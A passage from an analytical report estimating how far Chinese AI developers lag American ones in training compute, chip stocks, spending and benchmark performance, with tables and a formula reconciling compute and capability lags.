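| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | None | 36 months so far |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | None | 28 months so far |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | None | 21 months so far |

The estimated lag behind GPT-3 depends on how much one trusts Inspur's report. Using ERNIE 3.0 Titan instead would give a lag of 19 months if Baidu trained it on at least 200 billion tokens. Using GLM-130B, which was about as large as GPT-3 and whose developers published both its size and its token count, would give 26 months.

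The lag for PaLM is the most reliable of the three completed ones. Google published PaLM's details, and without GLM-4 and Doubao-pro, the first match would be Qwen2-72B, another well-documented model, in June 2024, making the lag 26 months instead of 21.

The lag behind GPT-4 is much less certain. If training GPT-4 took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP or less, GLM-4 matched it after ten months. If Doubao-pro used slightly less compute than GPT-4, GLM-4-Plus was the first to match it, after 17 months. If both fall short, the next candidate with a usable estimate is Kimi K3, after 40 months, and only if Moonshot trained it on at least 34 trillion tokens.

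No known Chinese model comes close to Grok 3 in training compute. GLM-4-Plus used about a tenth of Grok 3's estimated compute, and Kimi K3 would have needed about 560 trillion training tokens to match it.

The three completed lags average 17 months, but the median of all six must be at least 21 months, because the three unfinished lags have already reached about that length and are still growing. However, the unmatched models aren't independent evidence, because a single Chinese run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would match Gemini Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B at once.

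### Why the lag grows when nothing is released

GLM-4-Plus has held the known Chinese record since August 2024, so the look-back lag is still measured from Gemini Ultra. The lag was 13 months at the end of 2024 and has grown by a month every month since.

This makes the increase more reliable than the lag. Suppose that Epoch AI overestimated Gemini Ultra's training compute and that Llama 3.1 405B was the first American model to use more than GLM-4-Plus. The lag would then have been five months at the end of 2024 and would be 28 months now, both about eight months lower than before, but the increase would still be 23 months. The increase would disappear only if a Chinese developer has set a new record large enough to change the starting date.

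A fairly modest Chinese record could shorten the look-back lag considerably, because the known American series has a wide gap between Gemini Ultra at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶. A Chinese run just above Gemini Ultra's level would need only 40% more compute than GLM-4-Plus, but would move the lag's starting date from December 2023 to February 2025. If a Chinese developer released such a model today, the lag would fall from 36 months to less than 22. Kimi K3 would have crossed that level if Moonshot had trained it on about 80 trillion tokens.

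### New runs, revised estimates and changed methods

A published lag can change even if nobody trains a new model, because databases revise their estimates. In mid-2025 the American record was Grok 3, with an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 13 times as much as GLM-4-Plus. The ratio has since risen only to 14, because Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Grok 3. That revision alone would have reduced the ratio to 10, and it offset most of the increase from xAI's release of Grok 4.

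Several other estimates changed between Epoch AI's mid-2025 list and a table from Epoch AI about half a year later:

| Model | Mid-2025 list | Later table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ (Low-precision) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ (Likely) |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ (High-precision) | 3.5 × 10²⁶ (Likely) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (Low-precision) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ (Speculative) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (Speculative) | No figure |

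The sixfold increase in the estimate for GPT-4.5 matters most. In the older figures, the largest American training run outside xAI was Claude Opus 4, with about four times the compute of GLM-4-Plus. In the newer figures it is GPT-4.5, with almost 11 times. At the 2.9-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for China, the time needed to catch up with the largest of these runs rises from 16 months to 27, although OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 before Epoch AI published the older list. The look-back lag stays the same.

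Country labels can change too. Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind's models as both American and British in its table from around the end of 2025, but as American only in one from mid-2026. Under the older labels, an analyst who selected models labeled only as American would have left out Gemini Ultra and started the present look-back lag from Llama 3.1 405B, released eight months later.

Unlike a new release, a late addition to the database can change earlier estimates of the lag. If Epoch AI discovered a very large Chinese training run from 2024, for example, the estimated lag would shorten for every date since then.

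Users can't easily reconstruct these changes from the latest download. DataHub's *All AI Models* lists the fields in Epoch AI's records, which include the time of the last change, the estimation method, and upper and lower bounds for compute, but no previous estimates. Anyone who wants to explain a change in the lag has to keep the old snapshot.

An analyst with two snapshots of the database can separate the causes by making one change at a time. Repeating the old calculation on the old list of models with the new estimates shows the effect of revisions. Adding older models that were missing from the first snapshot then shows the effect of better coverage, and adding models released since that snapshot shows the effect of new runs. Any remaining difference comes from the method, such as the choice of trend line, which shifted Epoch AI's January 2025 catch-up time by half a year.

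### Whether the lag widened

The compute ratio rose after 2024 unless the American estimates are badly wrong. It was an estimated 1.4 at the end of 2024 and 14 a year later. Epoch AI labels its Grok 4 estimate Speculative, but Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 came from different companies and have similar estimates. Even if Epoch AI overestimated both by a factor of three, the larger would still have taken about 3.5 times as much compute as GLM-4-Plus.

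In April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the gap in training compute between the best Chinese and American models had grown, "though not dramatically so". That is compatible with a tenfold increase in the ratio between the two countries' records since the end of 2024, because that was an unusually favourable moment for China. A year earlier, the ratio had been 38. Epoch AI thought the gap in the two countries' overall compute had probably not changed much, but expected American data centres and export controls to widen it in the near term. It also quoted Tang Jie of Zhipu AI, who said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

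The look-back lag probably widened too. Returning it to the 13 months of late 2024 would take a Chinese training run larger than Grok 4, about 14 times the known Chinese record. An undisclosed run between the levels of Gemini Ultra and Grok 3 would still leave a lag of more than 21 months. But if we exclude the estimates for the three closed Chinese models because we distrust them, the lag was already 22 months at the end of 2024, so one such run could mean that it has not widened since.

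The comparison with 2022 is less certain. Yuan 1.0 used only about an eighth more compute than GPT-3, so if Inspur's figure was slightly too high, the lag at the end of 2022 was 31 months rather than 15. If Baidu trained ERNIE 3.0 Titan on more than 550 billion tokens, the lag was nine months. The present lag of 36 to 45 months is longer than any of these, but it could have grown by anywhere from five months to three years since 2022.

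The lag also grew among the best-documented models, but by less. Qwen2-72B matched PaLM's training compute 26 months after PaLM's release. In the 28 months since Llama 3.1 405B was released, no well-documented Chinese model has reached even a third of its compute.

Chinese training compute has also grown more slowly than the trend Epoch AI fitted in January 2025. At that trend's 2.9-fold a year, compute would have risen from Qwen2.5-72B's level to 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the time Kimi K3 came out. Moonshot would have had to train K3 on about 87 trillion tokens to reach that. With 35 trillion tokens, compute grew about 1.8-fold a year between the two models, the same rate as during the slowdown of 2022 and 2023.

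## Checking the lag against chips, spending and model performance

The largest known American training run used about 14 times as much compute as the largest known Chinese one, and China's look-back lag is at least three years. Both figures depend on what developers disclose about individual models. Chip shipments, company accounts and test scores are mostly independent of those disclosures, so they can show whether a gap of that size is plausible.

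### How many AI chips China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about 7. These shares are based on customs records and on the chips that China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large computing clusters, found 75% of their total performance in the United States and 15% in China, a ratio of 5.

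ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips by origin instead:

| Origin | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Excluding chips rented abroad, China has about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the world total of 20 million, which is close to the customs-based share. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. But a colleague who worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve China's models also arrived at about 2.8 million. A reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflop/s at the end of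 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s.

Smuggled chips are among the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up public allegations of chips leaving legal supply chains, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total to account for undetected smuggling. Almost 90% of the alleged chips come from two cases, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed. The interval is wide mainly because Epoch AI assumed that journalists and authorities detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each one handles.

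The median estimate for smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's stock. If the customs-based figures miss all of these chips, adding them raises China's share from 10% to 13% and lowers the ratio from 7 to 5.5. At the top of the interval, the ratio falls to about 4. The correction may be smaller, because some smuggled servers probably appear in customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

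Chinese chip production is unlikely to close the gap soon. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if the company can't get foreign memory chips.

### The largest data centres

Large training runs are easier to carry out at a single site, so the size of the largest site is a closer check on training compute than the national stock. One of China's largest is Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks through satellite images. Analysts estimated the site's power use from its cooling equipment, and judged that a building was running when the images showed fans spinning on its cooling towers. By August 2026 the site had an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. *What Huawei's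 Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts this at roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the world's largest AI data centre.

We can estimate the hardware lag by checking when US companies had sites similar in size to Horinger. According to Epoch AI, a Google site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and xAI's Colossus 1 had 100,000 a month later. Horinger was therefore about two years behind. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028. Colossus 1 passed that level by February 2025, so the lag would grow to about three years unless China has a larger site elsewhere.

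At 30% utilization and an H100's 16-bit speed, Horinger could now perform 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, five times the estimate for GLM-4-Plus, the largest known Chinese training run. But from June 2025 until the spring of 2026 it had only about 19,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, just above the GLM-4-Plus estimate. It is therefore plausible that no run at this site has broken the record GLM-4-Plus set in 2024, though Chinese companies have other sites and rent chips abroad.

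### Why the national stock doesn't determine the largest run

China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents at home could perform 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilization. If Moonshot used 35 trillion tokens, pretraining Kimi K3 took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which all those chips could perform in half a day. These chips could support a training run several times the size of Grok 4's, so something other than the total number of chips limits the largest Chinese run.

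National chip totals are a limited check on the lag in training compute, partly because many companies share the chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. It describes a scenario in which China pools two-thirds of its national compute in one project, which would then have at least as much as OpenAI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in compute at 9 to 1 and considers such pooling as an objection to relying on that advantage.

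Serving users takes chips away from training too. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting daily demand already used up the vast majority of his side's compute, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions in July, three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

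Chips with the same rating also aren't equally useful for training. Nvidia's H20, which China bought in large numbers, is slow at arithmetic but works well for answering users. Nvidia won't service large clusters of smuggled chips. Blablová and Rahman describe the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expect developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them. According to ChinaTalk, communication delays probably rule out large-scale training on the million or so H100-equivalents rented abroad. But the reader who cited the government speech thought Chinese restrictions on exporting user data were the bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument, since a training run inside one foreign site hardly depends on the connection to China.

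Export controls therefore have more effect on a whole ecosystem than on individual training runs, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues.

### What developers spend

Denain and Wu used the stock-market filings of Z.ai and MiniMax to compare their research computing with OpenAI's, and estimated how much of it went to final training runs:

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
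|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai on research computing and 35 times as much as MiniMax. On final training runs, it spent 18 times as much as Z.ai and 15 times as much as MiniMax. A smaller developer can narrow the gap in training compute by copying what already works and running fewer experiments. The high share of research computing spending that MiniMax put into final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate for a video model, and leaving out that model's family lowers it to about 12%.

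These ratios measure the gap between the two countries only indirectly. They compare OpenAI with two fairly small Chinese companies, which probably makes China look further behind than it is. But OpenAI's figure is older than the others, and American spending has grown since, so the ratios may also understate the gap. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

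Alibaba, a much bigger company, is also well behind. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* contrasts Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Much of this money pays for cloud services rather than training.

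Lin gave a larger range, saying that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times the computing resources of Chinese ones. With fivefold yearly growth, that corresponds to a look-back lag of 17 to 34 months. Lin was in a position to know Alibaba's resources but had only outside information about OpenAI's, and he was talking about total resources, not single runs. Still, most of these comparisons between companies give a ratio of about ten or more, so a gap as large as the 14-fold one between the largest known runs does not appear only in the databases.

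### How far behind Chinese models are in performance

The lag appears much shorter when measured by performance. Epoch AI compared Epoch Capabilities Index scores day by day and found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The comparison leaves out the first record-setting model on each side, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because they probably weren't at the true frontier. In mid-December 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was about 145. The best American score had last been at that level in April, just before OpenAI released o3, so the lag was eight months.

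Estimates for 2026 are shorter still, but most compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks AI agents can complete. A June 2026 chart, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, shows the lag falling from almost ten months for DeepSeek-V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

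*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026. The model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The lag is 64 days if counted to November 4, when Moonshot released the weights, and 52 days if counted to October 23, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's paid service. The lag also depends on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that on another index from the same firm, the model scored above Fable 5.1 at launch and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

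Some observers still think the lag is longer. In November 2026, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

### Reconciling the two lags

The compute lag can be long even when the capability lag is short, because training methods improve over time. A Chinese model trained today with current methods can match an older American model that used more compute but worse methods.

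Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor of h each year and that everyone benefits at the same time. If R is the compute ratio and g is the leader's yearly growth in compute, then:

capability lag = ln R / (ln g + ln h)

With a tenfold ratio and fivefold growth, the lag is 17 months if methods never improve. If efficiency improves threefold a year, it is ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months. The table gives the lag in months for other combinations, again with fivefold growth in compute:

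| Compute ratio | No improvement | 3× a year | 6× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 30 | 25 | 15 | 12 | 9 |

Ho and colleagues give a central estimate of sixfold, and *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a range that starts at sixteenfold. If some of the models behind the higher rate took little compute to train because their developers used other models' outputs, that rate already includes part of what it would have to explain.

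The same formula also shows how much remains unexplained. With fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, a lag of four months corresponds to a gap of only 2.5 times. A tenfold compute ratio then leaves a factor of about four for other causes:

| Capability lag | Factor left to explain, 3× a year | Factor left to explain, 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 4.1 | 3.2 |
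| 3 months | 5.1 | 4.3 |

Shared progress therefore accounts for most of the difference in the long-run average, but not for the shorter lags of 2026.

### Wrong compute estimates

The tenfold ratio may be too high for comparing the most capable models, because the most capable American models aren't always the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 and Grok 4 a score of 147, although it estimates that Grok 4 took almost eight times as much compute. GPT-5 took an estimated 4.4 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, which scored 145. With that ratio, the formula predicts a lag of five to seven months, which leaves no discrepancy to explain in late 2025. But Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-235B also scored 145, with a third of Qwen3-Max's compute. Comparing GPT-5 with that model gives a ratio of 14 and a predicted lag of nine to 12 months.

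Nobody can repeat this calculation for 2026, because American developers haven't disclosed enough about their best models. If those models used only three times as much training compute as Kimi K3, the formula would give a lag of four to five months, with no other explanation needed. The evidence on chips and spending makes such a small ratio unlikely but doesn't rule it out, since American companies may use most of their extra computing power for experiments and serving customers.

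An error in the Chinese figures is a less likely explanation. To use four times the middle estimate of Kimi K3's training compute, Moonshot would have had to train the model on about 140 trillion tokens or do a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

The measured capability lag could also be wrong, because it covers only released models. According to eWeek, Tang Jie thought the gap might be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. Any such models would make the true capability lag longer and leave less to explain.

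### Better methods

Chinese developers might be improving their methods faster than American ones. DeepSeek invented a more efficient reinforcement learning technique and a form of attention that needs less memory. Epoch AI cites both as signs of good research. A comparison of two well-documented models also favours this explanation. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B scored 145 with 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released less than two weeks later, scored 140 with almost the same compute.

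But OpenAI had a better model than gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5, which it released two days later. Epoch AI thinks companies with more compute are more likely to find better methods, because testing ideas at scale takes a lot of compute. OpenAI and Google, for example, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Companies with more compute can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

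Chinese developers can also copy American methods. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. The AI Futures Project argues that secrets leak in both directions, making a large difference in methods hard to sustain. The formula already assumes that everyone has the same methods at once, so copying can't explain a lag shorter than the formula gives. In practice, copying takes time, and a new training run may add another three months.

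### Tuning for the tests

Tuning models for tests would shorten the measured capability lag most on tests with public questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to 10 months behind on private ones, a difference of about four months. If the four-month lag of 2026 is too short by the same amount, the true lag is eight months, which is about what a tenfold compute ratio gives with shared progress alone. The correction would be smaller for an index that already includes private tests, and the paper's comparison used only about 110 results.

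The choice of tests affected how far behind Kimi K3 first appeared. scaling01 notes that its launch results, taken at face value, put it level with American models released one to seven weeks earlier, but used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* suggests that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, citing the Yi model, whose score dropped on new data.

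However, Mozilla measured the length of tasks that models can complete, rather than their answers to exam questions, and its estimate of a 4.4-month lag is still close to Epoch AI's. The rush of subscribers to Kimi K3 also suggests that people found the model useful, but not necessarily that it was as good as American ones.

### Training on American models' outputs

Epoch AI considers distillation the most plausible way for companies with little compute to keep up. American agencies allege that several Chinese companies have used it. Distillation takes surprisingly little data, as about four billion tokens are enough to pass on much of DeepSeek-R1's ability to another model. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

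It is unclear how much training on other models' outputs helps. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but such outputs were only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the practice narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" without closing it. A reduction of that size would roughly match the factor left to explain in 2026.

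But distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has limits. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8%, while smaller models trained on its outputs scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. Learning to reason across many kinds of task also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, and the developer has to pay for that training. American companies use distillation too, so it can shorten the lag only to the extent that it helps Chinese developers more.

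Recent restrictions may provide a test. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and model outputs simultaneously. Parekh suggests that the American lead, now between three and six months, could grow to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives the same upper figure. Nine months is close to what the formula gives for a tenfold compute ratio and shared progress. But because the restrictions affect both chips and outputs, a longer lag would not by itself show which had mattered.
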